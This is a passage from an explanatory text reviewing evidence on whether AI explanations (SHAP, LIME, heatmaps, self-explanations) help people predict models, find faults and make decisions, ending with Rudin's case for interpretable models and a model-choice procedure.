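The ranking of step-by-step reasoning first and SHAP sentences second may not reflect how much insight each gives into a model, because the prompts that Hong and Roth print don't give the judge the passage. A quoted sentence therefore supplies missing text, which may contain the answer to the second question. This would also explain why rewriting helped so little. In one example, the original sentence mentions both an invention in 1804 and a patent in 1805, and the rewritten version keeps only the patent.

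Two of Hong and Roth's own checks partly support this reading. A random sentence from the passage added 4.5 points for Llama 3, so some of the gain comes from simply having more text. The sentence SHAP chose still did much better, perhaps because an important sentence is more likely to help with related questions. When the judge used Llama 3's reasoning to predict the other two models, it gained 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama 3 itself, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to the model that wrote the reasoning.

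The size of the gain also depends on the stand-in. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from SHAP sentences for Llama 3 fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five stand-ins of different strengths. Explanations from models specially trained to explain themselves helped the weaker stand-ins, so a test using only a weak one would have made the training look successful. But the same explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong, and this hurt the stronger stand-ins.

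### When the stand-in ignores the explanation

A stand-in can also score well by doing the network's task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues asked four language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, which did tasks such as sorting biographies by occupation or film reviews by opinion. Half of the test texts were ones the classifier had mislabeled, so a stand-in that always gave the true label would score 50%.

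On several datasets, Qwen-3.5-9B scored above 70% when it was given only the task and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. Even a model that matches all of the classifier's correct answers must also reproduce at least 40% of its mistakes to score 70%. Qwen presumably reproduced these mistakes because the same texts were hard for both models to classify.

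Explanations added little because the language models standing in for people could already predict many of the classifier's outputs from general knowledge. LIME's word weights, written reasons and descriptions of the concepts inside the classifier only slightly improved the predictions of three stand-ins, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the opposite pattern. On IMDB film reviews, the stand-ins gave the true label nearly every time, whatever the prompt contained. Explicitly telling Qwen-3.5-9B to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

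In Poché and colleagues' tests, explanations most clearly helped the stand-ins on a dataset of emotions with labels such as anger and annoyance, where a stand-in can't easily solve the task alone. On an easy task, a small gain could mean either that the explanation is poor or that the stand-in didn't need it, and you can't tell which from the score.

Hiding the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", doesn't stop explanations from leaking the prediction. The stand-in then has to learn what each class means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this setup with a worthless explanation that only names the predicted class, such as "surgeon" when the classifier predicts "surgeon". It beat every real method based on concepts because it revealed which name belonged to which number. Adding up SHAP values exploits the same leak, although here the stand-in learns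 to match names to numbers from the training examples.

The models standing in for people had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger models might use explanations better, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes, using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, having several AI models stand in for people, and including a worthless explanation as a control, as they did. People should also answer some of the test questions, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which used both human participants and AI judges. If people and the AI models rank the explanations differently on the same questions, the AI scores are weak evidence of whether people understand the network.

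## Using explanations to find faults and make decisions

People usually want to predict a network's output for some further purpose. A developer wants to find faults before the network goes into use, and a doctor or loan officer wants to know whether to accept a particular prediction. Both tasks require judging whether the network is right, which is harder than predicting its output.

### Data scientists and planted faults

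Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP on an ensemble of decision trees. The other six had a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves themselves can be plotted. The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked questions designed to reveal six problems.

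| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| The ages of 10% of the high earners replaced with 38, the average age | 4 of 11 |
| Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 possibly unsuitable for predictions today | 10 of 11 |
| Explanations of 20 errors too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

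Participants noticed an average of about 2.5 of the six, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

The false ages were visible in the plots, because the model had learned to predict higher incomes at exactly age 38. One participant using the additive model saw the spike, couldn't explain it and decided that it "makes sense". A SHAP user ran a statistical test on the same faulty data, got a matching result and concluded, "All's good!" In both cases the plot correctly showed what the model had learned. The participants took the match between model and data as a sign that both were right, but the model had learned the error from the data.

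Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Across all groups, roughly two thirds gave favourable ratings. Some participants in the first study trusted SHAP because it was popular, including one who reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

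Everyone in these studies had one of the two tools, so the results don't show whether people would have found more or fewer faults without either tool. The models were also not neural networks, although a SHAP plot for a network looks the same and can lead to the same mistakes.

### Mislabelled examples and misleading backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020) tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on image networks with known faults. For one network, they put every bird in the training photographs against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy.

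Most of the heatmaps revealed this fault. The researchers scored their similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the background, with 1 meaning identical. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, which square the gradients or measure their variance over noisy copies of the image, scored below 0.08 but did well against a less strict ideal.

Wrong labels were much harder to find. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared heatmaps of the same image from a network trained with its correct label and one trained with its wrong label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method. The heatmaps were probably similar because they show which part of the image the network relied on, and the animal is in the same place whatever its label.

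They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound network, 2 or 3 for one that relied on backgrounds, and 1 or 2 for one trained on wrong labels. The testers were therefore best at rejecting the network trained on wrong labels, even though the heatmaps did not reveal its fault. They rejected it mainly because its predictions were often visibly wrong. A developer searching for wrong labels should probably also start with examples where the label and the prediction disagree.

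### Faults that nobody suspects

The researchers in the bird and dog test knew to look at the background, but a developer usually has no such hint. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on a spurious signal, one that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. One network estimated age groups from X-rays of hands, and every training image of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag. Other networks learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background.

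To confirm that a network used the signal, Adebayo and colleagues took images without it that the network assigned to other classes, added the signal and counted how many switched to the class it was linked to. They called this share the spurious score. A network counted as faulty above 0.85 and as sound below 0.1 for every signal and class. The test takes only a few lines of code if `f` returns a row of class scores for each image and `add_signal` pastes in the suspected signal:

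```
def spurious_score(images, add_signal, target):
    before = f(images).argmax(axis=1)
    others = images[before != target]
    after = f(add_signal(others)).argmax(axis=1)
    return (after == target).mean()
```

When an X-ray carried the tag, heatmaps from the faulty network were fairly similar to a heatmap of the tag alone (0.65 to 0.81). But heatmaps from a sound network that didn't rely on the tag also highlighted it (0.46 to 0.61), so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network depends on it. With the blurred background, the methods worked poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

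X-rays without the tag contained nothing suspicious to highlight. The faulty and sound networks still produced different heatmaps, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. A developer can't make much use of that difference, because measuring it requires a sound network for comparison, and retraining alone can change an explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. Only some participants received a warning about spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

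| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which measures the effect of a named concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Heatmaps made people less willing to recommend the faulty network, but the median rating fell only to 3, which is neutral. It fell below neutral only when people had both a warning and TCAV, which tests for a concept the user has already named. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may still be effective for unknown signals, and proposes a different way to score them. Even if the explanations contain enough information to detect a fault, a person still has to notice it.

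### A watermark on photographs of horses

Explanations have exposed real faults too. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses a well-known case from 2019, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues found that heatmaps for an image classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. They then established that the watermark was specific to that class in the data. The decisive evidence came from editing the pictures. Without the watermark, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car, it answered "horse". (The classifier was of an older type, not a neural network.)

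*Feature salience* disputes the lesson many people draw from this case, that heatmaps can systematically reveal what a model has learned. Attribution methods can highlight features that stand out but aren't useful for the task, such as the hospital tag for the sound network. The heatmap gave Lapuschkin and colleagues good reason to suspect a problem, but they needed the edited pictures to rule out a false alarm.

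Looking at heatmaps one by one also reveals only faults that people can see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes checking a whole dataset instead. The method ranks image regions by their average attribution in three networks: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex. A region is suspect if the tested network's ranking resembles the sensitive-attribute network's ranking more than it should. The user must still name the attribute in advance.

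### How much explanations improve decisions

The most useful evidence on decisions is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles. It covers experiments in which people chose between fixed options, such as two diagnoses, and measures how often they chose correctly. The effect sizes are standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual results.

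| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations and AI alone (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

An effect of 0.09 is small. If results follow a bell curve, the average person given explanations would do better than about 54% of people who saw only the AI's prediction, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. The better studies do not establish whether explanations help.

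People who had an AI with explanations did much better than people who had no AI, with an effect of 0.52. This figure includes the benefit of the AI's predictions, so it does not measure the benefit of the explanations alone.

Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The differences between these types were not significant, so the meta-analysis gives little reason to prefer one over another. It doesn't cover effects on speed and excludes experiments in which people saw explanations only after answering, so that they could learn for later tasks.

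### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Explanations can increase trust in a model or agreement with it without leading to better decisions. Suppose an AI chooses between two answers and is right with probability p. People accept a share r of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is then

p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Let r be the share of the AI's right answers that people accept, and w the share of its wrong answers that they accept. An explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones if it raises r more than w. But people's accuracy can rise even when both increase equally. If the AI is right 84% of the time, raising both r and w by five percentage points adds 0.84 × 5 − 0.16 × 5 = 3.4 points to accuracy. People catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, and their accuracy improves only because they agree more often with an AI that is usually right. Experiments should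 therefore report r and w separately.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that earlier studies mostly used an AI far more accurate than its users. In one, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, and the AI did so 87.0% of the time. People who had the AI's help and its explanations reached 74.6%, so using the AI alone would have been best.

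Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people and chose tasks on which the AI and an average person were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, with about 100 participants in each condition. The explanations were words highlighted by LIME or phrases chosen by one of the researchers for the reviews, and short written arguments for the admission test.

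On the beer reviews, people alone averaged 82% accuracy and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone, so they contributed something beyond the AI's answers. With LIME's highlights for the predicted answer, they reached 88%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence on the other tasks either. Replacing LIME's words with the researcher's phrases didn't help, so more faithful attributions alone would probably not have raised accuracy.

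On the beer reviews and the admission test, explaining only the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. Because the AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, agreement with its wrong answers had to rise about five times as much as agreement with its right ones for the effects to cancel out there. On the book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were obvious and people had learned to rely on it less.

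Highlighting only the words that support an answer can draw attention away from the rest of the text. In one review, a reader could stop at a highlighted positive opening and miss the negative ending. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI had low confidence. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. On the beer reviews, 70% of people found the AI useful when this display used phrases chosen by a researcher, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

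### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a model used in a hospital has learned something wrong. The study included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

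Clinicians first assessed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six more with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
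|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. With the biased model, explanations reduced the harm by 2.3 points, but the interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat or made things slightly worse. Even a reduction of 7.2 points would not have eliminated the harm.

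Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its explanations, which were heatmaps over the X-rays, highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. A clinician had to notice that the model was using the bones, realise that they indicated age and then discount the prediction. Without a warning that the model might be biased, many people would probably not get as far as discounting the prediction.

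More recent clinical studies also find that most of the benefit comes from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad heatmaps added, but the last increase was not significant. The review judged only eight of its studies (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of fetuses. Adding explanations to the predictions did not significantly change how much they relied on the model or trusted it, but their confidence in their own estimates rose.

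Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor guide to these effects. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, attributions, counterfactuals and rules all increased clinicians' reported trust and understanding. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% considered it important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. The survey's summary gives no comparable figure for false diagnoses without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused that trust.

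How much explanations help also seems to depend on the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. But inexperienced people may be easier to mislead. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice.

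### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Over-reliance, the w in the formula above, is the tendency to accept an AI's answer when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer without checking it.

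They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. A maze suits this test because finding a route gets harder as the maze grows, but checking a proposed route for walls is fairly easy. On easy mazes, people relied too much on the AI equally often with and without explanations. On harder ones, explanations reduced over-reliance, especially when they were easier to follow. Over-reliance also fell when a right answer earned more money.

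Many of the disappointing results in other studies may have arisen because the explanations didn't make the AI's answers much easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention an experiment in which people guessed the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation listed its ingredients. Estimating and adding up the calories of each ingredient takes about as much effort as guessing the total.

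*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful for a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method. A feature attribution often can't help a person verify the answer, because it describes how the network reached its output, not whether the output is right.

Suppose a damaged copy of the XOR network has lost its second hidden unit and outputs 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are on. With (0, 0) as background, SHAP gives each input a value of 1. These values are exact and add up to the output, but they don't show that the output is wrong. Seeing that requires knowing the XOR rule, and someone who knows it can find the mistake without an explanation by counting the inputs that are on.

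Highlighting can help more when it shows people evidence they can judge. A radiologist can inspect a highlighted shadow, and a reader can check whether a highlighted sentence answers a question. But a loan officer can't use "income contributed 0.2" to check whether an applicant will repay.

Some experiments outside mazes have had good results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that people found highly reassuring. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises two experiments by Chen and colleagues, with census data and short biographies, in which showing similar examples was the only approach that improved people's overall accuracy. With the census data, people who saw attributions did worse than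 those who had no AI. People may find it easier to compare the case at hand with a similar one whose answer is known than with a list of weights, although examples had no clear advantage in Haag's meta-analysis.

At least one recent test found no improvement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% both before and after they saw its explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The experiment was too imprecise to rule out a moderate improvement or decline.

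Designers can also make people think before accepting an answer, for example by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that such measures, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced over-reliance in an earlier study, but that people also accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers. Participants in that study performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

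## Choosing between explaining a network and using an interpretable model

Nobody needs a separate explanation of a model that people can read directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that this is the kind of model to use for decisions about people's health or liberty. The argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation that always matched the network would be an equivalent model, so people could use it and discard the network.
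2. A useful explanation must therefore differ from the network somewhere, and the user can't tell where. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten.
3. For tables whose columns have a clear meaning, interpretable models are usually about as accurate as networks.
4. A network with an explanation therefore adds a risk of being misled and gains little or nothing in accuracy.

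### Whether explanations must be wrong

Rudin defines an explanation as a second model that imitates most of the original model's behaviour. Steps 1 and 2 hold for explanations of that kind. LIME's surrogates can fit very badly, as the fidelity measurements showed, and even a surrogate that predicts well may use different features from the original. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlations with age and criminal history.

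An explanation can be correct without describing the whole network. When the inputs add up to more than 1, the XOR network's output is exactly 2 − x1 − x2, but the network is still needed for other inputs. It is also correct, though incomplete, to say that switching x1 off at (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 1.

An approximate explanation of a network's reasoning can be good enough for a narrow question. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) shares most of Rudin's criticisms of post-hoc explanations, but accepts that one sometimes shows that a network misclassified an image because it relied on the wrong part of the image. Critics quoted in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* call these explanations "fool's gold" because they only approximate the model's reasoning, but that objection would apply to any summary of a model, including its accuracy.

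Step 2 is therefore too strong, but a weaker version holds. An explanation is reliable only for the question it answers, and readers often use it to answer a different one. That still favours an interpretable model when nobody knows in advance which questions will come up.

### Rule lists, sparse trees and scoring systems

Rudin's best-known example of an interpretable model comes from an algorithm called CORELS. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 answers about each person. If 1% of answers contain a typing mistake, about 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one.

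However, the comparison is weak evidence about neural networks. Rudin notes that COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, and that people could probably understand it if its owner published it.

CORELS and similar algorithms for decision trees look for the model that minimises

share of training examples misclassified + λ × size of the model

With a penalty of λ = 0.01 for each rule, another rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Finding the best model can take a lot of computation. A tree with four leaves computes XOR exactly, but the usual algorithm chooses one split at a time, and splitting on either input first does not improve the predictions. An algorithm that compares whole trees would find the four-leaf tree.

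A scoring system is a linear model whose weights, called points, are small whole numbers. Rudin shows one that uses five questions to predict arrest within three years of release. Someone aged 40 or over with no prior arrests gets −1 point, which corresponds to a risk of 11.9%. Someone aged 18 to 24 with no prior arrests gets 1 point, which corresponds to a risk of 50%. A judge can see how heavily the score depends on age and can object to it.

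### How a generalised additive model works

A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each weight of a linear model with a curve:

output = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_m(x_m)

For classification, the output is usually in log-odds. Many GAMs build their curves from splines, which are smooth pieces joined together, and penalise curves that bend too much. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a newer kind of GAM, builds its curves from many small decision trees.

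When one feature changes and the rest stay fixed, the output changes by the difference in height between the two points on that feature's curve. A curve for body temperature, for example, can be lowest at 37°C and rise on both sides. If its height is −0.3 at 37°C and 0.5 at 39°C, the higher temperature adds 0.8 to the log-odds for every patient, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. SHAP with independent filling would give one point on the same curve, measured from the curve's average, so it would leave out what happens at other temperatures.

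No sum of separate curves can compute XOR, because switching x₂ on would change the sum by the same amount whether x₁ was on or off. The usual remedy is to add a term for a pair of features, g₁₂(x₁, x₂), which software can draw as a heatmap. For XOR, the heatmap would be the table of four outputs. An EBM can include such terms for selected pairs.

The curves can be hard to read. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that EBMs and similar models often learn shapes too irregular to check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative limits each pair term to a simple bump, and its accuracy was close to that of ordinary pair terms on six datasets. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that GAMs with similar accuracy can have visibly different curves, so one model's curves are not the only reasonable account of the data.

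The curves also don't show cause and effect. In the pneumonia example, a GAM would give asthma a negative value. The pattern would be visible, but a doctor would still have to recognise that it came from better treatment. The data scientist who decided that a spike at age 38 made sense was looking at a GAM.

### The accuracy gap on tables

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that a dataset may have a great many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that an interpretable one may be among them. This is a reason to expect step 3 to hold often.

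Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that had tested both generalised additive models (GAMs) and neural networks, on a total of 430 datasets, and found that neither was consistently better. Networks tended to perform better on larger datasets and those with more features, although this advantage shrank over time. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven GAMs with seven other common models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

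The newest networks change this comparison. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. The benchmark rates models with Elo scores, as in chess, so a 400-point lead means an expected 10 wins for each loss. The table gives ratings from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Every model except Kumo-Tabular is tuned and combines several versions of itself.

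| Model | All 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained network | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| RealMLP, an improved MLP | 1,476 | 1,464 | 1,670 |
| Ordinary MLP | 1,271 | 1,298 | 1,249 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

An EBM is about as accurate as an ordinary MLP, so someone who has trained an ordinary MLP on tabular data may well be explaining a network they don't need. Going by the ratings, an EBM would beat RealMLP on about 22% of datasets and Kumo-Tabular on only 2%. When TabArena began in 2025, an EBM would have beaten the best single model on about 17%. Step 3 was therefore easier to defend when Rudin wrote than it is now.

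Elo ratings count wins but ignore their margins. On average, the best model for each dataset had an error 20.6% lower than the EBM's. For two-class problems, TabArena measures error as 1 minus the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.90, an error 20.6% lower means an AUC of about 0.92. This difference could matter a great deal in cancer screening but very little in choosing who receives a catalogue.

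TabArena's EBMs are also harder to interpret than a single EBM, because averaging the probabilities of several GAMs in classification does not produce another GAM. A single tuned EBM configuration rates 1,220 overall, 34 points lower than the ensemble.

How the models compare also depends on the choice of datasets. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that EBMs ranked above XGBoost on regression datasets from an older collection, the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. XGBoost is well ahead of EBMs on TabArena's regression datasets.

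TabArena's ratings don't cover sparse trees or scoring systems. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets from the Penn collection. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best, and single decision trees did clearly worse. In classification, EBMs led slightly, but most methods' scores overlapped heavily, including those of optimal sparse trees. A small tree may therefore lose little accuracy in classification, but only a test on the data in question can confirm this.

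Interpretable neural networks may be a third option. *XNNTab* (2025) describes one that outperformed other interpretable models on nearly all of its test datasets and performed almost as well as XGBoost.

Rudin would object that benchmarks keep the data fixed. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. This is a good reason to start with an interpretable model, but a network can also learn from the corrected data, so the final model doesn't necessarily have to be interpretable.

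### Images, language and systems already in use

The case for interpretable models is weakest for images and language. A GAM with one curve per pixel would be inaccurate and uninformative, because each curve would ignore the surrounding pixels. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into them, for example by having the network compare the image with known cases.

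Heatmaps are still not sufficient on their own. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. A heatmap can lead people to suspect that a network relies on a particular feature, as with the watermark on the horses, but they have to edit the picture to test that.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This seems easier to enforce, and it would let buyers compare the black box with the alternatives. But auditors often cannot choose the model, and someone examining a system already in use still has to query it or explain it.

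### Why a readable model can still be misused

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its predictions alone or its weights as well. The predictions were the same in every condition.

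In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, although following them would have made them more accurate on typical apartments.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. For an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's price. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave similar results.

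Too much information may have caused the difference, which almost disappeared when the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual. People who saw all eight weights were also the worst at predicting the model's output.

The experiments show that people can predict a model's output and still miss its mistakes. They don't show that an explained network would have done better, because the hidden models came without post-hoc explanations.

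### A decision procedure

1. Start with the data. If the inputs are images, sound or free text, a network is usually necessary, unless people can first turn them into a few meaningful measurements. If the data are a table, go on to the next step.
2. Measure the accuracy gap. Train a linear model, a small tree or scoring system, an EBM and a well-tuned network on the same data, and compare them on several held-out parts. If the gap is no larger than the variation between those parts, use the simplest model that does as well as the rest.
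3. If a gap remains, try to close it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends GAMs as a gradual step between linear models and more complex ones, because adding interactions shows how much accuracy each gain in complexity buys.
4. Convert what is left of the gap into consequences. If the network would find 12 more cases of sepsis per 1,000 patients, choosing the interpretable model means missing those 12. If it would find only one more, a hidden fault like the asthma pattern is probably the greater danger. When little is at stake, the extra work of building an interpretable model may not be worthwhile.
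5. Ask who has to understand the result. A nurse who calculates a risk at the bedside needs a scoring system, while an auditor with a week to spare can study 30 curves. A rejected applicant needs to know which changes would alter the decision, and direct queries can establish that for either kind of model. Whichever model wins, test it with the people who will use it, include cases it gets wrong, and flag unusual inputs.
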